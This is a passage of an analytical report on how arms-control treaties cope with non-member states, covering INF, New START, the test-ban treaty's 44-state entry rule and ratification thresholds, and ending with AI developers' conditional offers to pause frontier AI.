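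### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft.

China remained free to build the missiles that the two members had given up, and it built many. By 2019, more than 90 per cent of its missiles were in the banned range, according to Thakur (2019), in *China’s Role in the India–Pakistan Nuclear Dynamic*. India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea had such missiles as well. All five countries are much closer to Russia than to the United States, and Russia was the first to complain. In 2007 President Putin told American officials that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries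 joined. That October, Washington and Moscow jointly appealed at the United Nations for all states to renounce these missiles, and Russia followed with a draft agreement in 2008. No country with such missiles accepted. If China had accepted, it would have given up most of its missile force, while the United States and Russia would have given up nothing more because they had already destroyed their missiles in that range.

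Russia then developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States said publicly in 2014 that the missile was within the banned range, and it left the treaty in August 2019. The Diplomat says this missile ensured the treaty's collapse. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, he complained that it was keeping to the agreement while both Russia and China built missiles of the banned type.

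Russia's violation, the 9M729 missile, would probably have been enough on its own to end the treaty. The United States had kept to the treaty for two decades while China's missile force grew, and from 2014 its formal complaint was about Russia alone. China's missiles did make the United States less willing to save the treaty, because American commanders in the Pacific wanted weapons it banned. Countries outside the treaty may also have contributed to Russia's violation, if Putin's complaint in 2007 was sincere. That is hard to judge, because the 9M729 was also very useful against Europe.

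After 2019, Russia pledged not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States had not deployed them. NATO governments put little trust in this pledge because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2024, the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, mainly because of China. When Russia dropped its pledge in August 2025, it cited American deployments in Asia as well as Europe.

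Thakur predicted that American missiles in the Pacific would threaten weapons deep inside China, that China would respond by expanding its nuclear force, and that India and then Pakistan would react in turn. China did expand its force, but too early to fit the prediction well. It was digging hundreds of new missile silos by 2021, three years before the American launcher reached the Philippines. China may have been preparing for such deployments or may have had other reasons.

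### New START and the demand to include China

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed one five-year extension, which Biden and Putin agreed to in 2021, according to the German broadcaster DW. The treaty could not legally be extended again beyond 5 February 2026.

The treaty was in trouble well before then, and not because of China. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. But Russia continued to observe the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes a high-confidence American assessment that Russia had not exceeded them on any large scale.

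In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after they expired if the United States did too. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping the limits informally for six months, but neither president had approved this (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

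The American explanation was mainly about China. Rubio, in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, which he published as secretary of state the day after the treaty expired, argued that China's expansion had made agreements between Washington and Moscow alone obsolete. He said that China had gone from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020, with Russian support. Mazza (2026), in *Why New START Had to End*, gave the growth of all the outside arsenals between 2011 and 2025:

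| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 200 | 600 |
| India | 80–100 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 90–110 | 170 |
| North Korea | fewer than 10 | 50 |

Together these four countries went from around 400 warheads to 1,000, but only the Chinese and North Korean ones matter much for American restraint. China's arsenal hardly grew during the treaty's first nine years, if both Rubio's and Mazza's figures are right. This helps explain why Biden was willing to extend the treaty in early 2021 and Trump was unwilling to replace it with a similar one five years later.

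The United States also had complaints that concerned only Russia. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia's lead in tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, was an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. Rubio accused Russia of flouting the treaty for years, and wrote that the United States would have been binding itself unilaterally. NIPP, a think tank that defended the decision to let the treaty lapse, repeated that argument (NIPP 2026). The argument is weaker for the treaty's numerical limits, which Russia had kept to, than for inspections and data exchanges, which Russia had stopped.

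China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said the day after the expiry that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and repeated its old demand that the two superpowers cut first. China had given the first Trump administration much the same answer in 2020. Shen also urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. China therefore wanted the two largest arsenals to remain limited without accepting a limit itself, an arrangement that had in effect existed since 1972.

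Russia also faces an outsider problem, because New START did not cover Britain and France, American allies with about 500 warheads between them. In October 2026 the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks with Washington on strategic stability could not ignore their arsenals, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026). In December the Russian senator Alexei Meshkov called for negotiators to count the West's forces together if reductions ever resume, according to Aleshin's *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии* (2026). If this is a real condition for Moscow, and China's participation is one for Washington, a new agreement would need at least five members to hold. But Russia went without limits on British and French forces throughout New START, so it may be using them as a bargaining chip.

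The expiry of New START did not set off an immediate rush to deploy more weapons. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits, but "only as long as" the United States did. This is conditional restraint without a treaty or inspectors, and it is easy to end. TWZ, a defence news site, notes that American submarine missiles can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on type, and have often carried fewer to comply with New START. The navy also sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines and could try to reopen them. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, told senators that if the United States began a race to add warheads, Russia might add them faster.

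Diplomacy has moved slowly. According to the Kremlin, both sides agreed in February to start new talks soon (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026). By August there was no dialogue at all, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The November summit in Shenzhen produced a promise to discuss nuclear risks, but Reuters found no timetable for those discussions and no plan for arms control talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In December the Arms Control Association reported that there were still no negotiations with either Russia or China (*A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

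China's position may have shifted slightly. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if he cuts 2,000 American weapons, which he said would be hard. Xi's published summit statement called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noticed that it left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China will negotiate. One omission is weak evidence of a new policy. But if Trump's account is accurate, China has at least named a number that the two governments could negotiate over.

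China's build-up is the main reason the United States did not want another treaty like New START. It explains much less well why Washington ignored Putin's offer to keep to the old limits for one more year. Accepting would have weakened the United States little against China, whose arsenal was still under half the size of the deployed American force, and would have given negotiators time to approach Beijing. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. Even if China had stayed at 200 warheads, the war in Ukraine and the end of inspections would have made a successor treaty difficult.

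### Clauses that bought time

The members of these treaties usually knew that an outsider might undermine the treaty, and they tried several ways to protect themselves, but none of these imposed any burden on the outsider.

An escalator clause keeps a nervous member in a treaty by letting it exceed its limit if an outsider builds up, but the other members can then build more too. For example, suppose Britain, the United States and Japan have fleets of 100, 100 and 70 ships, roughly the proportions they agreed in 1930 for smaller ships. If France adds 20 ships and Britain matches them, the United States may add 20 and Japan 14, so the 20 French ships could lead to 54 more among the members. Against France and Japan together, Britain would be only six ships better off than if it had not matched France, because Japan would be building as well.

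New START had no escalator clause. One linked to China's arsenal might have let the United States add warheads without leaving the treaty, but Russia would have gained the same right, although it has good relations with China and did not need it. The United States would then have faced more Russian warheads as well as more Chinese ones. An escalator clause suits members who all fear the same outsider, because it raises the limit for every member, including a rival that does not fear that outsider.

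Regional exemptions avoid this by leaving a member free only where the outsider is. They work best for things that cannot move. At their Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev considered letting the Soviet Union keep 100 intermediate-range warheads in Asia, where China was one of its concerns, and the United States keep 100 on its own territory. But the Soviet missiles were mobile, so Moscow could have driven or flown them back towards Europe, and Japan did not want them to stay in its region. In 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the Asian missiles too. A global ban was easier to verify, but it left the Soviet Union with none of these missiles facing China, and Russia was complaining about that gap twenty years later.

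A short term lets a government accept a limit without having to predict what an outsider will do decades later. Argentina and Chile committed to only five years, and New START ran for ten, with five more if both presidents agreed. But the limits expire on schedule even if both sides are complying and no replacement is ready. A government that wants to renew them must then win political support again, possibly when the outsider seems most threatening.

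With a withdrawal right, by contrast, the treaty continues unless a worried member acts to leave. This makes it easier to sign, but each member decides for itself whether events are serious enough to justify leaving, and one departure ends a two-party treaty. Others may dispute the exit. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. Notice periods give the other side time to respond. Finke suggests four months for an agreement on AI. The ABM and INF treaties required six, but their members did not use that time to find a way of keeping them.

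The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained a weaker safeguard. A member whose security was affected by changed circumstances could only call a conference to reconsider the terms. This protected the other members from a sudden naval buildup, but it did little for a government that felt threatened unless every member agreed to amend the treaty.

### Why superpower limits survived while China armed

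Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces for more than half a century while China stayed outside, which is the strongest evidence against blaming outsiders for the failure of such treaties. They signed SALT I, their first strategic arms limitation agreement, eight years after China's first nuclear test, and kept signing agreements as China's arsenal grew through the 1970s and 1980s. For several years they also broadly observed SALT II, which the US Senate never approved.

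China's small numbers are the main explanation. In 1982 its arsenal was less than 1 per cent the size of the American one. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that China and the other nuclear powers usually stayed out of these agreements but kept their forces too small to encroach on them. The superpowers' limits were also so high that each could deter China with weapons it already had. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each of them 6,000 long-range warheads, when China had a little over 200 warheads of all kinds, or about 4 per cent of the limit. China's arsenal equalled 13 per cent of the New START limit in 2011 and 39 per cent in 2025. These percentages somewhat overstate China's weight, because the limits covered only deployed long-range weapons, but the upward trend is clear. By 2025 the United States and Russia had cut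 their forces and China had tripled its arsenal.

The agreements also left each superpower other means of dealing with China. SALT limited intercontinental missiles and submarines but not medium-range missiles, so the Soviet Union could aim as many of those at China as it liked. After the INF Treaty eliminated them, it could still target China with bombers and intercontinental missiles. For the United States, better relations with China eased much of the remaining concern. In 1967 it had planned a missile defence specifically against China. Five years later it accepted the ABM Treaty, which ruled that system out, three months after President Nixon's visit to Beijing. China was still arming, but Washington had come to see it as a possible partner against Moscow.

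The Soviet Union worried more about British and French submarines than the United States did about China. In 1972 it announced that if America's allies enlarged their missile submarine fleets, it would have the right to add submarines of its own. The United States rejected this claim, and Moscow signed the agreement anyway. Moscow later demanded that the INF Treaty count British and French missiles, then dropped that demand too. Governments sometimes give up a condition when the rest of the deal is good enough, so the conditions that China, Russia and the United States are announcing now may not be final.

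Treaty members can therefore tolerate an outsider for decades if it is far behind and their own ceilings leave them a comfortable margin over it. American and Soviet negotiators secured that margin by setting generous limits, but China stayed far behind by choice, and no treaty obliged it to. China took more than half a century after its first test to reach even 300 warheads, and Washington had all that time to sign agreements with Moscow before it needed one with Beijing. A halt to frontier AI would offer less margin if Scher and colleagues are right that China is only about six months behind.

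## Treaties that waited for every key state to join

Negotiators can avoid limiting some rivals while others stay free by writing a treaty that binds no one until every important state has joined. The treaty's *entry-into-force threshold* sets which states, or how many, must ratify it first. (Ratification is a state's final consent, often after a vote in parliament. Signing comes earlier and commits the state to much less.) The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, has an unusually demanding threshold. Thirty years later, 188 states have signed the treaty and it is still not in force, although nuclear testing has almost stopped.

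### Why the treaty names 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and were taking part in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, in June 1996. Although these criteria are technical, the negotiators were mainly interested in eight states: the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the NPT. Almost all the others had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

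In *Unfinished Business* (2009), the disarmament researcher Rebecca Johnson describes how this rule came about. Many delegations wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, such as the 30 suggested by Japan or the 60 suggested by Australia. The United States wanted to require ratification by the five nuclear powers and some others. Britain, Russia and China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan too. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a number alone would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

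China, Russia and Britain each had their own reasons for wanting a strict rule. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure that China would join, and may have thought that China would stay out if India did. Britain had less to fear from India, but it thought a strict rule would let Pakistan sign knowing that the treaty would not take effect without India. Britain expected that India would then be alone outside the treaty and would eventually give in.

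The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, tried to soften the rule in June 1996. Under his proposal, if some of the named states had still not ratified after five years, 75 ratifications would be enough, unless a state that had ratified asked for a conference. A two-thirds majority at the conference could put the treaty into force, and any state that disagreed could postpone its own obligations. Britain, China, Russia and Pakistan rejected this. Russia may have been bluffing. A former American official told Johnson of a Russian memo suggesting that the five nuclear powers could conclude the treaty among themselves first. Few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew about the memo.

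According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), some diplomats had a more cynical explanation. They suspected that Britain, Russia and China wanted an excuse to resume testing in eight or ten years, which they would have if India kept the treaty out of force. The institute acknowledged that this might be a far-fetched conspiracy theory, and none of the three has openly tested since.

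### India's veto

India had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954. By 1996 it wanted the test-ban treaty to take effect only after all members had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years, a condition similar to Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 demand. It argued that a test ban alone would preserve the existing inequality. The nuclear powers had already run hundreds of tests and could keep refining their weapons in laboratories, whereas India had tested once.

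On 20 June 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would accept no limits on its nuclear capability while other states refused to eliminate their weapons. She also objected to the rule that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could not enter into force without India, because it put pressure on India to join a treaty that it had a sovereign right to refuse. The Acronym Institute understood her to mean that India would stay out but let the others go ahead if they dropped the rule. The others kept the rule, and in August India vetoed the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Ghose replied that India "will never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later".

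India's stated reasons were probably not its only ones. Vajpayee was prime minister for 12 days that May and, according to later reports, authorised nuclear tests immediately, but he lost power before anyone could carry them out. A government considering tests has a motive to find fault with any test ban. Still, the rule made things worse by giving a veto to the most reluctant participant. The Acronym Institute reported that most observers did not think India would have blocked the text without the rule.

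Britain's theory about Pakistan also failed. Pakistan got the rule it had asked for, then declined to sign until India did. The rule offered incomplete reassurance because signing restricts a state even before a treaty takes effect. The Arms Control Association notes that a signatory must not act against the treaty's object or purpose. If Pakistan had signed in 1996, it would have had to violate that obligation or renounce its signature to answer India's 1998 tests with its own.

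### Who is missing

Nine of the 44 states had not ratified at the start of 2009, and the number is the same today. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia, which ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position. Russia is still a signatory.

The table gives each missing state's position and what it appears to be waiting for. It draws mainly on accounts by Johnson and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation from about 2009 and 2010, so some of these conditions may have changed.

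| State | Position | Apparently waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Two-thirds of its own Senate |
| Russia | Signed; withdrew ratification | The United States |
| China | Signed | The United States, perhaps India |
| Israel | Signed | Assurances about inspections; a regional peace |
| Egypt | Signed | Israel, perhaps Iran |
| Iran | Signed | Israel |
| India | Not signed | Nuclear disarmament by the major powers |
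| Pakistan | Not signed | India |
| North Korea | Not signed | A bargain with the United States |

Several of these links lead to the United States, which is not waiting for any particular country. President Clinton was the first to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 51 votes against and 48 of the 67 votes needed for ratification. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. Johnson attributes the defeat more to hostility between the parties than to the treaty itself.

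American ratification might bring in Russia and China, and would put more pressure on Israel and Egypt. But it would probably not be enough for India, and the treaty cannot take effect without all nine holdouts. The 44-state rule is therefore stricter than the conditions the states themselves set. If China is not really waiting for India, the United States, Russia and China could keep a test ban among themselves while India and Pakistan stayed outside. If it is, the problem is harder, because India wants China, among others, to disarm.

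The easiest states to recruit are those whose ratification is not required for the treaty to take effect. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the European Union urged the remaining countries to ratify "without any preconditions". It also noted that Tonga had just ratified, which completed the Pacific region but brought the treaty no closer to its threshold.

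### Ten tests in thirty years

Between 1945 and the treaty's opening for signature in September 1996, states set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, or about 40 a year. The United States carried out more than half of them. There have been ten known tests since the treaty opened, counting explosions on the same day as one. India and Pakistan each tested twice in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. These three are the only ones of the 44 states that have never signed, and no signatory has openly tested since the treaty opened.

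The treaty is only partly responsible for the halt in testing. According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), the United States, Russia and Britain have observed testing moratoria since 1992, four years before the treaty was ready to sign. China and France kept testing into 1996, partly to complete their programmes before the ban. But the negotiations gave both countries a deadline for finishing, and signing made it more embarrassing to start again.

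Ghose argued in 2006 that the moratoria amounted to a test ban in practice. Any member could leave the treaty to protect its supreme interests, she wrote in *CTBT passing the test*, a journal issue from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and a government would break a moratorium for much the same reasons. The argument suited India, which had declared a moratorium after its own tests and did not want to sign the treaty.

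The treaty's monitoring network also works even though the treaty is not in force. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the network was only about 60 per cent complete and the explosion was smaller than one kiloton, a fraction of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. More than 20 stations recorded the tremor, and two weeks later a station in Canada, some 7,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive xenon.

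The network lacks the power to send inspectors. Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council can order an inspection of a suspicious site. Until then, a suspect state can refuse to let inspectors in.

### Threats to resume testing

This gap became important at the end of October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of War does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. It was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Russia then threatened to resume testing. Trump accused both Russia and China of testing, which they denied, according to Lederer (2026) in *UN spotlights nuclear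 weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive. An inspection six years later would probably find little. If the treaty had been in force in 2020 with both countries as members, the United States could have requested an inspection at the time.

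The United States has since worked on detecting such tests. It blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a "decoupled" nuclear test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. If the visits included test sites, they could partly replace the inspections that the treaty cannot yet provide. As of October 2026, no state had openly resumed explosive testing.

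### Could one test end the moratoria?

The testing moratoria are partly a chain of conditional restraint. Trump's "equal basis" condition makes American restraint depend on Russia and China, and in 2023 Putin said that Russia would test if the United States did. Ghose asked in 2006 whether India would feel free to test if China did. Pakistan tested after India did in 1998. Russian foreign minister Yevgeny Primakov warned at the 1996 signing ceremony that a single test before the treaty took effect might compel many countries to reconsider it.

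The first moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed after a country outside it tested a bomb. In March 1958 the Soviet Union promised to stop testing as long as the other nuclear powers, the United States and Britain, also stopped, and by the end of that year all three had. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, citing the French tests among its reasons, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. The French tests were probably more a pretext than a cause, since the Soviet Union had waited eighteen months after the first one and was by then in a crisis with the West over Berlin.

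More recent nuclear tests have led few other countries to test. The United States, Russia and Britain kept their moratoria while China and France tested in 1995 and 1996. India's tests in 1998 led to Pakistan's within 17 days, but no other country followed. No country tested in response to any of North Korea's six tests.

The danger of a nuclear test therefore depends heavily on which state conducts it. Few states based their own restraint on the countries that tested after 1996, and those tests freed at most one neighbour to test. An American test would be more dangerous because it would break the condition Russia has set for not testing and give China a good excuse to test. A Chinese test could then lead India to test, followed by Pakistan. India may be especially tempted because some Indian scientists doubt that the hydrogen bomb it tested in 1998 worked properly.

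The United States, at the head of the chain, would learn less from a new round of tests than China would, because it has already conducted more than 1,000 and China only 45. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. A careful American government would therefore hold back even after a small test by another state, so its restraint would not really be conditional. But a president who cares mostly about appearing equal to Russia and China might order a test, perhaps on suspicion alone, since Trump based his threat on tests that nobody had independently confirmed. The joint no-test commitment that the Brookings group proposed would not have removed this danger without some means of verification.

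### Barrett's theory of minimum participation

The economist Scott Barrett, who has written mainly about environmental treaties, explains that governments set thresholds to protect states that join early, as pledges that take effect together also do. He adds that the best threshold is often less than full participation, because requiring every state to join lets any one of them block the treaty.

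Suppose there are ten states. Each member of a treaty loses 4 by complying and gains 1 from every other member's compliance. Outsiders gain nothing. A state benefits from joining if at least five others join, and loses if three or fewer do.

| Ratifications required | If all ten are willing | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The first three each lose 2 until others join, so they may not dare to start | The same |
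| 6 | The first six each gain 1, the rest follow, and all ten gain 5 | Nine join and gain 4 each |
| 10 | All ten gain 5 | No treaty |

Six is the best threshold here. It is high enough to protect the first members, and once they have joined, the seventh state gains 2 by joining, the eighth gains 3, and so on. Barrett calls this tipping. A threshold of ten gives no better result when every state is willing to join, and it fails completely if one is not.

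The result changes if outsiders enjoy the benefits too, as they do when other countries stop polluting the air. With six members, each member still gains 1, but each outsider gains 6. A seventh state would get only 2 as a member, so it stays out. A threshold of ten members now looks better, because any state that refuses to join makes the treaty fail and loses its own gain of 5. The same mechanism made conditional pledges work in Reischmann's experiment.

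Barrett doubted that governments would carry out such a threat. If one state refused, the other nine could still gain 4 each by rewriting the rule and going ahead, and the refusing state would get 9. A state that expects them to do this has an incentive to refuse. A high threshold is therefore credible only if the others would actually prefer no treaty to one with a member missing.

For linked states, which states join matters more than how many. Pakistan would not be reassured by 43 ratifications if India's were the missing one. A treaty that takes effect after a set number of ratifications protects only governments that would be satisfied with any group of that size. That is a good argument for naming the required states, as Britain and China wanted, but it supports naming only the few that others are waiting for, not the 44 that the test-ban treaty named.

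A lower threshold would have put the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force years ago. By 2006, 132 states had ratified it, far more than the 60 Australia proposed or the 75 Ramaker proposed. The American proposal would also have kept it out of force, because it required all five nuclear powers to ratify, and the United States and China still haven't. Without those two, a treaty in force would have allowed inspections in many countries where nobody expects a test.

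A rule that didn't require every key state to join might still have persuaded a few holdouts to ratify the test ban. Johnson's example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed any 65 ratifications. When it was about to take effect in April 1997, the Clinton administration persuaded the Senate to ratify partly by warning that the United States would otherwise lose influence in the new organisation. But that convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which worried American companies. The test ban has no such trade penalty, and a country outside it benefits just as much when others stop testing.

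The states that have ratified the treaty could still agree to apply it provisionally among themselves, but they have not done so. Johnson proposed this in 2009 as a last resort if other efforts had failed by about 2012. In the 1996 negotiations, the United States objected that inspectors would lack full legal authority under provisional application. A provisional treaty also would not bind the states whose tests people fear most.

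### Treaties that started with fewer members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful example of tipping. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This ensured that the big consumers took part without naming any of them, and only a country that consumed more than a third of the total could have blocked the treaty alone. Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money, which helped bring in China and India. Industry also helped, since chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell instead. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

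The NPT had no such sanctions against ordinary trade, but it too began with a limited group. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France joined only in 1992, and by the end of 2008 the treaty had 189 members. Johnson thinks it would probably never have taken effect if it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities in 1968.

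India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty has held for nearly every other country because most did not make their own restraint depend on those four, and some that might have done so, such as Japan, had an American security guarantee. Partial coverage did not work where one country's restraint depended strongly on another's, as Pakistan's did on India's.

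The earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground, needed only three ratifications and took effect within three months. France and China never joined, but both later stopped testing in the atmosphere. France moved its tests underground in the 1970s, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice over fallout in the Pacific, and China stopped atmospheric testing in 1980. The treaty helped create a standard that influenced even the states that had rejected it, though this took more than ten years for each.

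### A waiver for each state

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, by default required every country in the region to ratify it and outside powers to accept two protocols before it took effect. But each state could waive these requirements for itself and be bound at once, so willing states could go ahead while cautious ones waited. By April 1969 eleven states had waived them, and the treaty's organisation could begin work.

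Brazil ratified in 1968 but did not use the waiver, so it would not be bound while Argentina stayed out. Both countries ran nuclear programmes that worried their neighbours. After they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities, Argentina ratified in 1994 and Brazil waived the remaining requirements the same year. Cuba was the last country to ratify, in 2002. The treaty let the other countries go ahead for 25 years without Argentina and Brazil and was still in place when the two changed their minds, though it did not itself end their rivalry.

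The waiver works much like pledges that take effect together, except that each government decides for itself when others have done enough. Australia suggested a version of it for the test ban. Critics objected that a test ban needed a shared monitoring network that somebody had to pay for and run, whereas Tlatelolco's members could rely on separate inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some delegations also suggested letting a state ratify the treaty without being bound by it until "State X" had ratified. That would have suited Pakistan, but nobody formally proposed it.

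### A veto before there is a text

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so a single member can block a treaty before it is negotiated. In 1995 the Conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Talks began in 1998 but soon lapsed. In May 2009 the members agreed to try again, but Pakistan then blocked the work and kept blocking it in the following years.

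Pakistan objects that India has more of this material and that a ban on new production would make the difference permanent. It wants the treaty to deal with existing stocks too. It also complains that India's nuclear agreement with the United States lets India import uranium for its power stations, which frees India's own uranium for bombs. Like China in 1982, Pakistan is the state that is behind and objects to a freeze.

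The other members could negotiate the treaty in another forum, as Australia did with the test ban, but India might refuse to join without Pakistan, and perhaps China would then refuse to join without India. Pakistan's veto is also useful to governments that have their own doubts. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer produce material for weapons. China has not, and it does not have to say whether it would sign as long as Pakistan objects.

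### Egypt's condition about a different weapon

Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention as long as Israel stays out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Egypt's restraint on chemical weapons therefore depends on Israel's restraint on nuclear weapons. Israel has signed but not ratified the chemical convention, and ratifying it would not meet Egypt's stated condition.

Egypt gave up much of its bargaining power over nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT in 1981 while Israel stayed out. Egypt keeps some pressure on Israel by staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, although this has achieved little. The convention has more than 190 members and has held without Egypt because few of them make their restraint depend on what Egypt does.

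## Who is waiting for whom in advanced AI

No government seems to have made an offer on frontier AI comparable to those that China, India and Pakistan made on nuclear weapons. American politicians cite China's progress as a reason not to stop, but they have not promised to stop if China does. The explicit offers so far have come from AI companies and their employees. Most of the links between governments are only inferred from their rivalry.

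### What the companies have offered

The clearest offer is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. The company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer assumes that developers around the world have a way to check on one another, which nobody has built yet. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, add that well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. Those terms would have to cover what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

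Lawfare remarked that Anthropic, a market leader, was publicly offering to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same. Anthropic's wording, "we expect that we would," is only a prediction and does not commit the company to halting.

Anthropic's condition also covers any rival near the frontier without naming one, whereas Pakistan's always concerned India. The group of rivals near the frontier can change during a pause, because followers get closer while the leaders stand still. A laboratory that was too far behind to matter when the pause began might be able to end it a year later.

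On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), more than 1,100 people, including Amodei and several chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. They wanted the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted to be able to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. With simultaneous rules, no company would have to slow down first.

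Critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Anthropic answered in June that one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because its pause would mainly put a different company in front.

In September Amodei proposed three steps, which depend on other developers to different degrees. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

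According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also thinks the democracies can slow down without China only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. American restraint would therefore be unconditional at first and become conditional on China's once the lead was gone. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last a year and American development would be delayed by six months. If they stopped completely, the lead would last six months and the delay would be the same. Followers that depend on copying would take longer to catch up, so the Americans might be able to delay for longer.

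In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits instead. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June offer to join a pause that everybody could verify. "Infeasible" may only mean that nobody can yet verify a pause, which Anthropic had already said. But if a pause is also undesirable, it's unclear why Anthropic would join even a verifiable one. A government counting on the June offer would want to know whether it still stands.

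### How a company's condition reaches a rival state

Some of the developers Anthropic is waiting for are Chinese. An American company has no power to inspect them and little to offer in exchange for their restraint, so governments would have to make that bargain.

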